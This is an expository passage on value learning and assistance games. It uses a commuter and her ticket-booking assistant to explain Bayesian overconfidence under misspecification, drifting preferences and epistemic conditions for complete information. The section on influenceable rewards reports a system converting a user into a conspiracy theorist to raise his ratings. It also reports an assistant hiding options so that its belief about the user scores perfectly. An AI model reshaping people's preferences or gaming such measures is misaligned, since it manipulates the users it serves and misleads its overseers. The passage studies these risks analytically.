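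Rounding can turn a small probability into zero. A program that stores only the probability of "save money", as a standard 64-bit number, will round it to exactly 1 once slow trains lead by 27. The program computes the probability of "save time" by subtraction, so that probability becomes zero and stays there. Storing the log-odds instead avoids this.

The assistant's belief can also stop changing because it gets no more evidence. Suppose it takes over all bookings as soon as it is more than 90 per cent sure, which happens when the odds reach 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. In one case in 17, it will have picked the wrong objective. If Rosa then never books another ticket and never complains, the assistant will stay 94 per cent sure of that wrong objective indefinitely. The theorems don't apply here because they assume an endless stream of data.

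### When no candidate is right

Now suppose Rosa wants a seat, an objective that is not on the assistant's list. The slow train has free seats on 60 per cent of mornings and the fast train on the rest, so she picks the slow train with probability 0.6. Neither candidate objective predicts that probability, but the log-odds for "save money" still rise by an average of $(0.6 - 0.4)\ln 4$, or about 0.28, per choice. The assistant passes 99 per cent after about 17 choices. After 60 slow trains and 40 fast ones, it puts the odds that she wants to save money at about a trillion to one. It will then book her on the slow train even on mornings when only the fast train has free seats.

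The same tickets could have come from a money-saver who errs 40 per cent of the time instead of the assumed 20. The assistant would then be overconfident but have the right objective. A wrong model does not always lead to a wrong objective, and the posterior is the same whether it does or not.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the model is wrong, the posterior eventually concentrates, under certain conditions, on a set he called the asymptotic carrier. As *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) restates the result, this set consists of the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real distribution of the data. For the seat-seeker, the divergence is about 0.105 for "save money" and 0.382 for "save time", and the difference is the 0.28 by which the log-odds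 rise. The posterior concentrates on "save money" because that hypothesis predicts her tickets less badly. The calculation doesn't include how much harm the assistant does by acting on it.

The set may contain several hypotheses, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges to any distribution over them. If Rosa finds a seat on the slow train exactly half the time, both candidates have a divergence of 0.223, and the log-odds between them wander with no overall trend. Even so, after 100 choices there is a 76 per cent chance that the agent is more than 99 per cent sure of one objective or the other, and it will keep changing its mind about which.

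| Rosa's real share of slow trains | Average change in log-odds per choice | Choices needed for 99% | Where the belief goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.83 | about 6 | Save money |
| 60% | +0.28 | about 17 | Save money |
| 51% | +0.028 | about 170 | Save money |
| 50% | 0 | No fixed trend | Back and forth |
| 49% | −0.028 | about 170 | Save time |

Biologists have met this problem when using Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees from genetic data. They had long noticed suspiciously high probabilities for particular trees. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, traced this to models that are nearly equally wrong, where the method tends to give one model a high probability and the others low ones. A reader's comment under the blog post *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024) suggests "bagging" as a remedy, which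 means drawing many new data sets at random from the observed one, computing a posterior for each, and averaging the posteriors. For a record of 54 slow trains and 46 fast ones, the ordinary posterior for "save money" is 99.998 per cent, while the bagged one is about 79 per cent, which is much more sensible for someone whose choices look like coin tosses. But bagging only lowers the agent's confidence and cannot introduce the possibility that Rosa wants a seat.

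The table also shows that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the conclusion. Moving from 51 to 49 per cent takes the assistant from near-certainty about money to near-certainty about time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude more generally that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves a similar result, but its experiments were more encouraging. Across several human biases, the error in the reward shrank consistently as the model of the human improved. The two findings are compatible because a worst case need not be typical. The table suggests that we should expect trouble where the data barely favour one candidate over another.

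Some errors in the system's model of the human are far worse than others. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) simulated people who were still learning their way around a grid, and a system that observed them, sometimes with the wrong model of how they learned. With the wrong kind of model, the posterior probability of the true reward hardly rose above 4 per cent even after 181 demonstrations. Getting one parameter of the learning process wrong did much less harm.

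If a rival hypothesis fits the principal's behaviour perfectly, the assistant will eventually reject the true objective even if its model of how someone with that objective behaves is only slightly wrong. Suppose the assistant expects a money-saver to take the slow train 82 per cent of the time, and also considers the hypothesis that Rosa is indifferent and takes it 80 per cent of the time out of habit. If she is in fact a money-saver who takes it 80 per cent of the time, the true objective loses about 0.0013 in log-odds per choice, and after some 3,500 choices the assistant is 99 per cent sure that she acts out of habit. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) finds a similar effect in a strategic setting. A firm can normally profit from customers' suspicion that it may be committed to high quality, but it loses that advantage if customers expect even slightly better results from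 a committed firm than any real effort can produce.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends Berk's result to very large hypothesis sets, showing that the posterior again gathers near the closest points and giving rates of convergence. But positive prior probability near the closest hypothesis is not always enough for this, as Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show by example in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*. The posterior can behave badly even in ordinary regression. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fitted a standard model that assumes equally noisy data points to data in which the noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and worse models with more and more parameters. Giving an agent a longer list of objectives therefore does not safely make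 up for an incorrect account of noise.

### When the agent shapes its own evidence

Berk assumed that the learner's actions do not affect the data, but a value-learning agent acts on its belief, and its actions affect what it sees next. Suppose Rosa has no strong preference and, 60 per cent of the time, accepts whichever ticket the assistant preselects. The assistant preselects the slow train if it leans towards "save money" and the fast one otherwise, and it ignores the effect of preselection on her choices. Each choice then moves its belief, on average, 0.28 further in the direction it already leans. The first few tickets therefore largely determine which objective it becomes certain of.

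The assistant's influence on Rosa's choices can also work against its current belief. This could happen if the assistant books for thousands of commuters and assumes they all have the same objective. When it believes the objective is "save money", it fills the slow train, so Rosa, who wants a seat, takes the fast one 60 per cent of the time. Her choices weaken that belief until the assistant switches to "save time" and fills the fast train, which sends her back to the slow one. The cycle then repeats, so the belief never settles.

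*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) extends Berk's theorem to such cases. It shows that the posterior eventually concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth given how often the agent has taken each action so far. This lets the authors track the frequency of actions without tracking the belief. In some known examples, the actions never converge but their frequencies do, and the frequencies would plausibly converge for the assistant that fills trains too. In other examples, even the frequencies keep changing.

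If behaviour does settle, it settles on what economists call a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which the agent's action is the best one under a hypothesis that best fits the evidence this action produces. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) reviews later work showing that a suitably strict equilibrium of this kind may not exist, which explains some cases of endless cycling, and that penalising complex models can eliminate certain cycles.

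### Objectives that change

All the theorems so far assume a fixed objective. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) restates Doob's theorem for this case and adds that the posterior variance also converges. But a person's objective may change. If Rosa switches between saving money and saving time with probability 0.01 before each trip, even an endless run of slow trains never makes the assistant more than 99.7 per cent confident that she wants to save money. Its confidence drops back to 98.7 per cent before each new ticket, because she may have switched.

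Gradual change has the same effect. Let $\theta$ be what Rosa would pay, in euros, to arrive ten minutes earlier. Between trips it moves by a random amount with variance $q$, and each trip gives the assistant a noisy reading with error variance $r$. Assume normal distributions, and let $P$ be the assistant's variance after a reading. The drift raises it to $P + q$ before the next trip. Combining a belief of variance $P + q$ with a reading of variance $r$ gives a new variance of

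$$\frac{(P+q)\,r}{P+q+r}$$

The uncertainty stops shrinking when this equals $P$. Multiplying out gives $P^2 + qP - qr = 0$, and the positive solution is

$$P = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4qr}}{2}$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $r = 1$, $P$ is about 0.095, so the assistant will always be unsure of Rosa's price by about $\sqrt{P}$, or 31 cents. If the price were fixed and the assistant started with no information about it, the variance after $n$ readings would be $r/n$, which falls below 0.095 at the eleventh reading and keeps falling toward zero. If the price drifts more slowly, so that $q$ is a hundred times smaller, $P$ falls only by a factor of about ten.

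An assistant that wrongly assumes a fixed price will average all its readings and report a variance of $r/n$, which is 0.001 after 1,000 trips. But the average includes outdated prices, so its real error variance is about $qn/3$, or 3.3. The assistant believes it is accurate to within about 3 cents when it is typically off by 1.80 euros. The opposite mistake does little harm. If Rosa's price is fixed and the assistant allows for drift, it overestimates its error variance, reporting 0.095 when the real value is about 0.05.

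Engineers who expect change therefore keep giving new data a minimum weight. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), for example, does this by using a constant step size in its updates. Some lag still remains. *PREFER* (2026) tested two methods for personalised review summaries on a simulated user whose interests shifted. Both methods adapted late, and one recovered poorly.

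Researchers disagree about whether preferences drift forever. *PEARL* (2026) calls constant drift unrealistic and argues that people's preferences change for a time and then stabilise. It simulated users whose preferences changed over three rounds of training and then stayed fixed for seven. A method that explored during the change finished 3.6 points ahead of one that always exploited its current estimate. If preferences settle, the variance can shrink towards zero again from that point. But the agent has to find out that they have settled, and the losses in the previous example favour assuming some drift until there is good evidence against it.

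A further problem arises when the agent itself changes what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes this by adding the person's changing reward function to the standard model of sequential decisions. In one example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once converted he rates each further dose at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them converts him, because the total returns to zero after two steps and is positive from the third. A system that serves only his initial ratings leaves him alone. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one and even pulls him back if he loses interest, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because a locked-in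 Bob asks for more of the same.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways to define what the system should pursue and finds that each either rewards undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. One of the cautious definitions allows only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no system. For Bob, the only such policy is to do nothing. The problem would remain even if the system knew exactly what Bob wants at every moment, because knowing both of his reward functions would not settle which one to serve.

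Later work addresses both parts of the problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring and governing how AI systems influence the formation of preferences, instead of matching behaviour to existing preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants that model a user's changing values may gain a hidden incentive to make the user more predictable. For example, an assistant that hides the fast trains until Rosa no longer wants them ends up correctly certain of her current objective. It would score perfectly on a measure that only compares its posterior with what she now wants.

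### How false certainty shows

A high posterior shows only that a candidate objective is more probable than the other candidates. A posterior predictive check tests whether it also fits the data, by comparing its predictions with what was observed. An assistant convinced that Rosa wants to save money expects her to take about 80 slow trains in 100, with a standard deviation of 4. The seat-seeking Rosa took 60. The assistant's odds in favour of "save money" are a trillion to one, yet a Rosa with that objective would take 60 or fewer only about four times in a million.

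However, this warning comes late. The assistant typically passes 99 per cent confidence after 17 choices, when the shortfall is only about two standard deviations and could plausibly be chance. The shortfall reaches three standard deviations after 36 choices. Rosa's corrections provide the same information during use. A confident assistant should expect her to overrule about one in five of its slow-train bookings, so if she overrules two in five, that is a reason to doubt the model.

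Calibration tests are common, but they cannot replace this comparison. They run a method on data simulated from its own model and check whether it recovers the right values. In *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*, an analysis of horsefly evolution passed such tests, yet trees simulated from the fitted model differed in shape from the inferred trees.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a robot arm that checks whether its candidate objectives can explain a person's input. In one example, a person pushes the arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the candidates involves distance from the table. A standard method would pick whichever candidate fits the push best. This robot also estimates how rational the person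 appears under each candidate. If she looks nearly random under all of them, the robot concludes that its list is probably missing something and learns less from her input.

For Rosa, this means letting the assistant estimate her error rate. After 60 slow trains in 100, "save money with 40 per cent errors" is about 35,000 times as likely as "save money with 20 per cent errors". The high error rate is a warning, but it also removes the misfit, because the model now predicts exactly 60 slow trains. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise, especially if its list is long and flexible. They expect only much more input, and more varied input, to expose the error.

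A check also finds only the discrepancies that someone thought to look for. Suppose Rosa takes the slow train from Monday to Thursday and the fast one every Friday, when she has to collect her son. She takes the slow train on exactly 80 per cent of days, so a check of totals finds nothing wrong. A count by weekday would reveal the pattern.

Some false beliefs fit everything the agent observes. Game theorists call a situation self-confirming if everyone acts on beliefs that the feedback from their own play cannot contradict. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) extends the idea to players who suspect that all their models are wrong, and proves that more informative feedback leaves fewer self-confirming situations. If the slow train has free seats on 80 per cent of mornings, Rosa would take it equally often whether she wanted a seat or wanted to save money,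 so the assistant could be wrong about her objective and still pass every check against her tickets. It could find out which she wants by recording which train had seats, or by asking her on a morning when the slow train is full.

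## What the agent must believe about the principal's beliefs

Even if the assistant has correctly settled on "save money", doubt can remain one level up in the belief hierarchy, as in the example of the receipts in Rosa's mailbox. Complete information rules out such doubt at every level. The levels never end, so nobody can check them one by one, but Bach and Perea prove that it is enough to check three conditions on a single player's beliefs.

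### Types and what they encode

Their starting point is an epistemic model, a compact description of who believes what. Each player $i$ has a set of choices $C_i$, a set of possible utility functions $U_i$ and a set of types $T_i$. A function $b_i$ assigns to each type a probability distribution over what the other players might choose, which types they might have and which utility functions they might have:

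$$b_i : T_i \to \Delta(C_{-i} \times T_{-i} \times U_{-i})$$

The subscript $-i$ means everyone except $i$, and $\Delta$ means the set of probability distributions. A type describes only beliefs. The model specifies the player's own utility function separately and assumes the player knows it.

For now, treat the assistant's aim of serving Rosa as a utility function $s$ that the assistant knows. Leave out beliefs about choices, because complete information concerns only utilities. One type for each player is then enough to describe an assistant with even odds on Rosa's objective:

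$$b_A[a] = \tfrac12\,(r, \text{money}) + \tfrac12\,(r, \text{time}), \qquad b_P[r] = (a, s)$$

The assistant has type $a$ and gives each objective a probability of one half. It is certain that Rosa has type $r$, whichever objective she has. Type $r$ is certain that the assistant has type $a$, so the assistant is certain that Rosa knows the probabilities it assigns. It is also certain that she knows it is certain of this, and so on. The two formulas generate every level of this hierarchy.

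Bach and Perea keep every player's full list of possible utility functions and ask when one player's beliefs still leave no doubt about them. A type together with a utility function, such as $(a, s)$, expresses complete information if a single utility function for each player generates all of that player's beliefs about utilities. The assistant is then certain that Rosa's objective is $u$, certain that she is certain the assistant's is $s$, certain that she is certain the assistant is certain hers is $u$, and so on at every level. The definition includes the utility function as well as the type because it compares others' beliefs about the assistant's utility with the assistant's actual utility.

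### The three conditions

Bach and Perea only number their conditions, so the names in this list are added for convenience:

- **Transparency.** The player believes that every other player is right about the player's own utility function and beliefs about utilities.
- **Credit.** The player believes that every other player takes the player to be right about that other player's utility function and beliefs about utilities.
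- **Agreement.** The player believes that the others share its beliefs about third parties, meaning their utility functions and their beliefs about utilities.

These are correctness conditions because each requires a belief that someone else's beliefs are right or match one's own. A type, together with its utility function, expresses complete information if and only if it meets all three. With one agent and one principal, there are no third parties, so Agreement holds automatically.

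The proof for two players is by contradiction. Suppose the agent $(a, s)$ meets Transparency and Credit but considers two different principals possible, $(r_1, u_1)$ and $(r_2, u_2)$. Transparency implies that $r_1$ and $r_2$ are both certain that the agent has utility function $s$ and the beliefs of type $a$. They therefore have the same beliefs about utilities at every level, so the two principals can differ only in their objectives $u_1$ and $u_2$.

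The principal with objective $u_1$ is certain that she faces type $a$, which gives $u_2$ a positive probability. So she thinks the agent considers an objective possible that she does not have, which means she does not take the agent to be right about her. This contradicts Credit, under which the agent considers no such principal possible.

Only one principal $(r, u)$ can remain. The agent is certain of her and she is certain of the agent, so the same two utility functions appear at every level of the hierarchy. Conversely, if there is no doubt at any level, everyone the agent can imagine is certain of the same utility functions, and the conditions hold.

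Transparency alone determines much of what the agent must believe about the principal's beliefs. If the agent believes that the principal sees its beliefs correctly, it knows what she believes about utilities, because she believes the truth about the agent. It can then doubt only her objective.

### No condition follows from the others

Bach and Perea give three small examples, each of which breaks exactly one condition. Alice is the player whose beliefs they examine.

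| Players | What Alice believes about the others' utilities | What the others believe | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | Even odds between two utility functions for Bob | Bob is certain of Alice's utility function and type | Credit |
| Alice and Bob | Certain of Bob's utility function | Bob gives even odds to two utility functions for Alice | Transparency |
| Alice, Bob and Claire | Certain of both, with $u$ for Claire | Bob is certain that Claire has a different utility function, $u'$ | Agreement |

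Alice knows the types in each case, so she knows what the others believe. The example in which Credit fails has the same structure as the model of Rosa and her assistant above and the start of an assistance game. The agent is uncertain about the objective, the principal knows this, and the agent knows that she knows.

Transparency fails if, for example, the assistant is sure Rosa wants to save money but thinks she suspects it of earning a commission from the railway. It has no doubt about her objective, but it believes she doubts its objective. Agreement matters once the assistant serves two people. Suppose it is certain that Rosa's husband wants to save money, but believes Rosa is certain he wants to save time. Its information is still incomplete, even though it has no doubt about anyone's objective.

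### Two ways to be in doubt

An agent that still doubts the objective must therefore give some probability to Transparency or Credit being false. If it is certain that Transparency holds, then every principal it considers possible can see that it is unsure, so it is certain that the principal does not credit it with knowing her objective.

It can also keep Credit and give up Transparency. Suppose the assistant thinks Rosa is equally likely to want to save money or time, but believes that she overestimates what it knows. Whichever she wants, she is certain that the assistant knows it. Four more types describe this. Rosa's type $r_m$, who wants to save money, is certain that she faces an assistant $a_m$ that is certain of $(r_m, \text{money})$, and $r_t$ and $a_t$ do the same for time. The real assistant assigns probability one half to each of $(r_m, \text{money})$ and $(r_t, \text{time})$.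 Both types of Rosa believe that the assistant is right about her, but they are wrong about what it believes.

The two kinds of doubt call for different behaviour. As before, the right ticket is worth 1 to Rosa, the wrong one 0, and the right one 0.8 if she has to buy it herself. If she knows that the assistant considers either ticket equally likely to be right, handing over the job is worth only 0.5 to her, so she buys the ticket herself and the assistant learns something from her choice. If she thinks it already knows which ticket she wants, she expects 1 from handing over, whichever ticket that is. The assistant then learns nothing from the handover and books the right ticket only half the time. If asking her reduces the payoff by 0.1, it would still raise the expected value from 0.5 to 0.9. Rosa would also learn that the assistant had not known.

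If the assistant that read the receipts knows about Rosa's uncertainty, it rejects both conditions. Rosa is not certain what the assistant believes, and she thinks it may not have read the receipts, in which case it would not be right about her.

### Complete information about the wrong objective

All three conditions are about what one player believes, and all three can hold for a player who is mistaken. Consider two types of assistant and two types of Rosa:

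| Type | Is certain that |
|---|---|
| Assistant $a_1$ | Rosa wants to save money and has type $r_1$ |
| Rosa $r_1$ | The assistant has utility function $s$ and type $a_1$ |
| Assistant $a_2$ | Rosa wants to save time and has type $r_2$ |
| Rosa $r_2$ | The assistant has utility function $s$ and type $a_2$ |

Suppose the real assistant has type $a_1$, and the real Rosa wants to save time and has type $r_2$. The assistant meets every condition because it is certain that she wants to save money, that she knows it believes this, and that she thinks it is right. Rosa also meets every condition from her side. She hands over the job expecting a fast train, but the assistant books the slow one.

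If Rosa did want to save money and had type $r_1$, the assistant's beliefs would be exactly the same, so examining them to any depth could not reveal the mistake. Bach and Perea present this restriction to one player's beliefs as a strength, because it lets them describe complete information without saying anything about what other players really think. For someone judging an agent, it is a warning, because the theorem describes the agent's certainty and doesn't address whether its beliefs are accurate.

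Assistance games exclude this mistake by assuming that chance draws the principal's objective from the same prior that the agent uses. Under that assumption, an agent that applies Bayes' rule correctly has zero probability of becoming certain of a false objective. One common prior fits all four types in the table. It gives probability one half to $a_1$ meeting a money-saving $r_1$ and one half to $a_2$ meeting a time-saving $r_2$, but zero to the pair that actually met. A real agent has whatever prior its designers gave it, and nothing guarantees that Rosa was drawn from that prior.

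The common-prior assumption is stronger than it looks. Tsakas (2016), in *Correlated-belief equilibrium*, recalls a result by Yossi Feinberg that a common prior exists if and only if the players can't agree on any bet in which one wins what the other loses. This includes bets that nobody could settle. In Tsakas's example, Bob pays Ann if she thinks it more likely than not that Carol will choose a certain strategy, and Ann pays Bob otherwise. That bet can't be settled because only Ann can say what she thinks, and her answer determines who pays.

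### An agent that does not know its own payoff

So far, the assistant has known its own utility function $s$. In an assistance game, Rosa's objective determines the assistant's payoff, so while the assistant is uncertain about her objective, it is also uncertain about its own payoff.

Bach and Perea suggest two ways to cover players who are unsure of their own payoffs, and say that the choice would not affect their results. One defines the player's utility function as an average over the possible ones. The other lets types hold beliefs about the player's own utility function as well, which enlarges the space of uncertainty from $C_{-i} \times T_{-i} \times U_{-i}$ to

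$$C_{-i} \times T_{-i} \times U_1 \times \cdots \times U_n$$

for $n$ players. They do not work out either version or apply it to assistance games. What follows is therefore an application of their suggestion, with no published proof behind it.

Averaging keeps the theorem as it is, but it suits only an agent with nothing left to learn. After one slow train, the assistant gives "save money" a probability of 0.63, so the slow ticket has an average value of 0.63 and the fast one 0.37. The assistant knows both numbers, but if it treats them as its fixed utility function, it will never ask Rosa anything. It would value asking first and then booking what she wants at only $0.63^2 + 0.37^2$, or about 0.53, because the tickets keep their average values whatever she answers. That is less than the 0.63 it expects from booking the slow train at once. Asking would actually secure a ticket worth 1, minus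 any penalty for asking.

The larger space avoids this problem. Let $\theta$ be Rosa's objective. Because $\theta$ determines both players' utility, the assistant assigns positive probability only to cases in which its utility function and Rosa's are both $\theta$, and it believes Rosa does the same.

Transparency now needs rewording. Taken literally, it compares Rosa's beliefs about the assistant's payoff with the actual payoff, which is now a fact about Rosa. An assistant certain of "save money" would then meet the condition if she wanted to save money and fail it if she didn't, although its beliefs were the same in both cases. For Transparency to remain a condition on the assistant's mind alone, it must require that, for every pair $(r, \theta)$ the assistant considers possible, type $r$ is certain that the assistant's payoff is $\theta$ and is right about the assistant's beliefs.

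With that change, the proof works. Suppose the assistant considers both $(r_1, \theta_1)$ and $(r_2, \theta_2)$ possible, with $\theta_1 \neq \theta_2$. By Transparency, type $r_1$ knows the assistant's beliefs, which give $\theta_2$ a positive probability. So a Rosa with objective $\theta_1$ thinks the assistant may have her objective wrong, and Credit fails. If both conditions hold, then, the assistant is certain of one objective, and therefore of what it is working for. The proof doesn't assume that the assistant knows its own payoff.

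Transparency also requires more than before. To be certain of the assistant's payoff, Rosa must be certain of her own objective, because the two are the same. An assistant that thinks she may not yet know what she wants therefore rejects Transparency. Rosa must also be certain that the two payoffs coincide, so Transparency fails here too if she suspects the assistant of earning a commission from the railway. The assistance game assumes that she is certain of both.

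### Certainty that has to survive surprises

A different account of payoff certainty does include the truth. *Interactive epistemology in games with payoff uncertainty* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2007) studies games with several moves. Each player has private information about the payoffs, and some uncertainty may remain even if all players pool what they know. The framework allows a player's payoff to depend on what someone else knows, as the assistant's does. It also suits the case where Rosa hasn't made up her mind, because pooling her information with the assistant's would not reveal the objective.

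In a game with several rounds and payoffs that may be unknown, players will act as they would if the payoffs were known, provided that the model of beliefs is rich enough and two conditions hold in addition to the usual assumptions about rationality. The actual payoffs must be the specified ones, and after every possible sequence of moves, everyone must be certain of those payoffs, certain that everyone is certain, and so on. Bach and Perea's theorem doesn't require the players' beliefs about the payoffs to be true or their certainty to last through a sequence of moves, since their game has only one round.

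Persistence matters because Bayes' rule is undefined after an event that had probability zero. Suppose the assistant is certain both that Rosa wants to save money and that she never makes a mistake, and then she buys the fast ticket. The assistant must give up one of these beliefs, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine which. It will conclude that she made a mistake if it gives priority to her objective, or that she wants to save time if it gives priority to her rationality. Battigalli and Siniscalchi therefore specify what each player would believe after every course of play, including those the player had thought impossible.

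Their opening example shows how much the second kind of agent can learn from one move. A second player doesn't know which of three payoff functions the first player has, and assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The first player then makes a move that would be poor under the most likely function, whatever happened next. If the second player still believes the first player is rational, the probability of that function falls from 1/2 to zero.

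An agent can thus begin with complete information and still be open to correction, depending on which belief it would give up first. Under the noisily rational model of the earlier sections, the agent effectively prioritizes its belief about the objective, because any choice the principal makes might be a mistake.

Giving priority to rationality has its own drawback. Battigalli and Siniscalchi consider players who are commonly certain of the payoffs only at the outset and would revise their view of the payoffs after a surprise. If the list of conceivable payoff functions is so long that any strategy is best under one of them, a surprising move is much weaker evidence of what the player plans to do next, because the player may simply have a different objective. Their theorem assumes that each player's payoff depends only on that player's own information, so it doesn't apply directly to an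 assistance game. But the difficulty is familiar, since many objectives can fit the same behaviour.

A posterior built from noisy choices never reaches 1. Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe near-certainty with a number $p$. Each player assigns probability at least $p$ to the actual payoffs, at least $p$ to everyone doing so, and so on. They treat common certainty as the limit as $p$ goes to 1, which learning could approach if both players see the same evidence.

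### Being right about objectives and being right about choices

The assistant can know Rosa's objective without knowing what she will do. Suppose both know that she wants exactly one ticket for the slow train, and each knows that the other knows. If each leaves the purchase to the other, she has no ticket, and if both buy one, she pays twice. Their information is complete, but they also need correct beliefs about each other's choices.

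Game theorists studied that kind of correctness first, because Nash equilibrium relies on it. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is best against the others' strategies. People who choose at the same time can respond only to what they expect, so, as Tsakas points out, the concept tacitly assumes that their expectations are right. According to Tsakas, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger proved in 1995 that Nash equilibrium is justified if the players share a common prior, all believe each other to be rational, and commonly believe what each of them expects the others to do. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, observes that nobody has explained how players would arrive at a common prior before the game begins.

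Perea's *A one-person doxastic characterization of nash strategies* applies this approach to a single player, setting out what the player must believe in order to choose a strategy that belongs to some Nash equilibrium. Two of the conditions closely resemble the ones for complete information. The player believes that the opponents are right about the player's own beliefs, as in Transparency, and that they share the player's beliefs about what third parties will choose, as in Agreement. The other two conditions are that the player believes the opponents are rational and believes they choose independently. Perea's conditions concern choices, whereas Bach and Perea's concern utilities, and an agent could meet either set without meeting the other.

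Assuming that people predict each other's choices correctly can also lead to a contradiction. Ismail describes two people who want to meet but prefer different places. If each knows that the other will correctly predict where he is going, each can go to his own favourite place and count on the other to follow. They end up apart, so at least one prediction was wrong. Ismail proves that, in general, players can't all know both that everyone is rational in this far-sighted sense and that everyone predicts correctly. An assistant's belief about Rosa's objective avoids this problem as long as her objective does not change in response to what the assistant believes.

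### Whether the players must be certain of the model

Each of these results describes the players' beliefs from the analyst's point of view. The analyst who writes down $b_A$ and $b_P$ usually assumes that the players know this description too. *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model* (Fukuda, 2021) shows how to test that assumption within the model.

Fukuda starts with a list of possible states of the world. Each player has a belief-generating map, which assigns to each state everything she believes there. A player is certain of her map if, in every state, she believes that she has the beliefs it assigns to her. Fukuda shows that this is equivalent to introspection, which means that whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it, and whenever she doesn't, she believes that she doesn't. For all the players to be commonly certain of the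 whole model, whenever any player believes something, it must be common belief that she believes it.

This is a very demanding test. Fukuda (2025), a later version of the paper, adds that under such certainty there is no difference between what everybody believes and what is common belief. If everybody believes that the instructor will be late, then it is common belief that each of them believes it, so everybody believes that everybody believes it, and so on. The student who says it aloud in the classroom would therefore not add anything to what the others already believe.

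An assistance game fails the test while the agent is uncertain about the principal's objective. Suppose Rosa wants to save money in one state and time in another. In the first state, she believes that she wants to save money. Common certainty of the model would require the assistant to believe that she believes this. But she believes it only in that state, so the assistant would have to be certain of her objective. The common knowledge in an assistance game must therefore be weaker. The players know what Rosa would believe in each state, but they need not know which state they are in.

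An agent can draw some conclusions without common certainty of the model, even when it is unsure of another's objectives. Bach and Perea describe two guests choosing what to wear to a party. Alice gets 3 for wearing blue, 2 for red and 1 for yellow, but 0 if Bob wears the same colour. Bob's payoffs work the same way, but Alice can't remember whether his order of preference is red, yellow, blue or yellow, blue, red. She can still rule out wearing yellow, because it never gives her more than 1, while choosing blue with probability 0.4 and red with probability 0.6 gives her at least 1.2 on average, whatever Bob wears.

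The same calculation rules out blue for a Bob who likes red best. A Bob who likes yellow best can work out that Alice won't wear yellow, so wearing it gives him 3 for certain, and he doesn't wear blue either. Alice therefore knows she should wear blue, which is sure to give her 3, even though she has no idea which Bob is coming.

Fukuda proves that arguments of this kind, which eliminate inferior choices one after another, need less than common certainty of the model. It is enough that the players commonly believe everyone is rational, and that each player reasons consistently, draws the implications of what they believe, and is certain of their own strategy and their own belief-generating map. They need not be certain how the others' beliefs arise. Researchers would need to test whether a trained system is certain even of its own beliefs.

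Assistance games often require more than this kind of elimination. A principal who teaches, as in the office-supplies example, must also be right about the agent's beliefs, and being certain about her own beliefs would not ensure that.

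## When certainty is shared by both sides

A principal can predict exactly what the agent will conclude from her choices if the two start from a common prior, every action is public, and both know how her choices depend on her objective.

### A record that both can read

Let $P_0(\theta)$ be the prior and $\sigma(a \mid h, \theta)$ the probability that a principal with objective $\theta$ takes action $a$ after the history $h$. Write $h_s$ for the public record up to round $s$. After $t$ rounds the agent's posterior is

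$$\mu_t(\theta) = \frac{P_0(\theta)\prod_{s=1}^{t}\sigma(a_s \mid h_{s-1},\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P_0(\theta')\prod_{s=1}^{t}\sigma(a_s \mid h_{s-1},\theta')}$$

The agent's own actions also appear in the record, but they cancel out. The agent doesn't know $\theta$, so given the record, each of its actions has the same probability under every objective.

By assumption, both players know everything on the right-hand side, so Rosa can calculate the assistant's posterior as well as the assistant can. The assistant knows that she can, so it knows what she believes about its posterior. She knows that too, and the same step works at every further level, because each level depends only on a record that both can see. The assistant's probability for "save money" is therefore common knowledge, at 0.63 after one slow train and 0.991 after four, even though Rosa's objective is not yet common knowledge.

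The derivation uses only part of the common-prior assumption. Rosa knows her own objective, so she needs no prior over it. She needs to know the assistant's prior, and the assistant needs to know that she knows it. A manufacturer could achieve much of this by publishing the prior.

### Which level fails first

If the assistant makes private observations, its belief becomes more accurate, and the first level to go wrong is Rosa's belief about that belief. This happened with the receipts in her mailbox. Suppose her mail program then shows her that the assistant has opened them. She is now right about its belief, but the assistant doesn't know that she has seen the log, so the doubt moves up a level, to what the assistant thinks she believes about its belief.

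Different priors do no harm here if both sides know them. Trouble starts when Rosa is wrong about the assistant's prior. Suppose she thinks it began at 0.5 when it really began at 0.3:

| Slow trains so far | Rosa's estimate of its posterior | Its actual posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.9990 | 0.9977 |

The second level fails again, but this time Rosa is mistaken where before she was unsure. The mistake shrinks as tickets accumulate.

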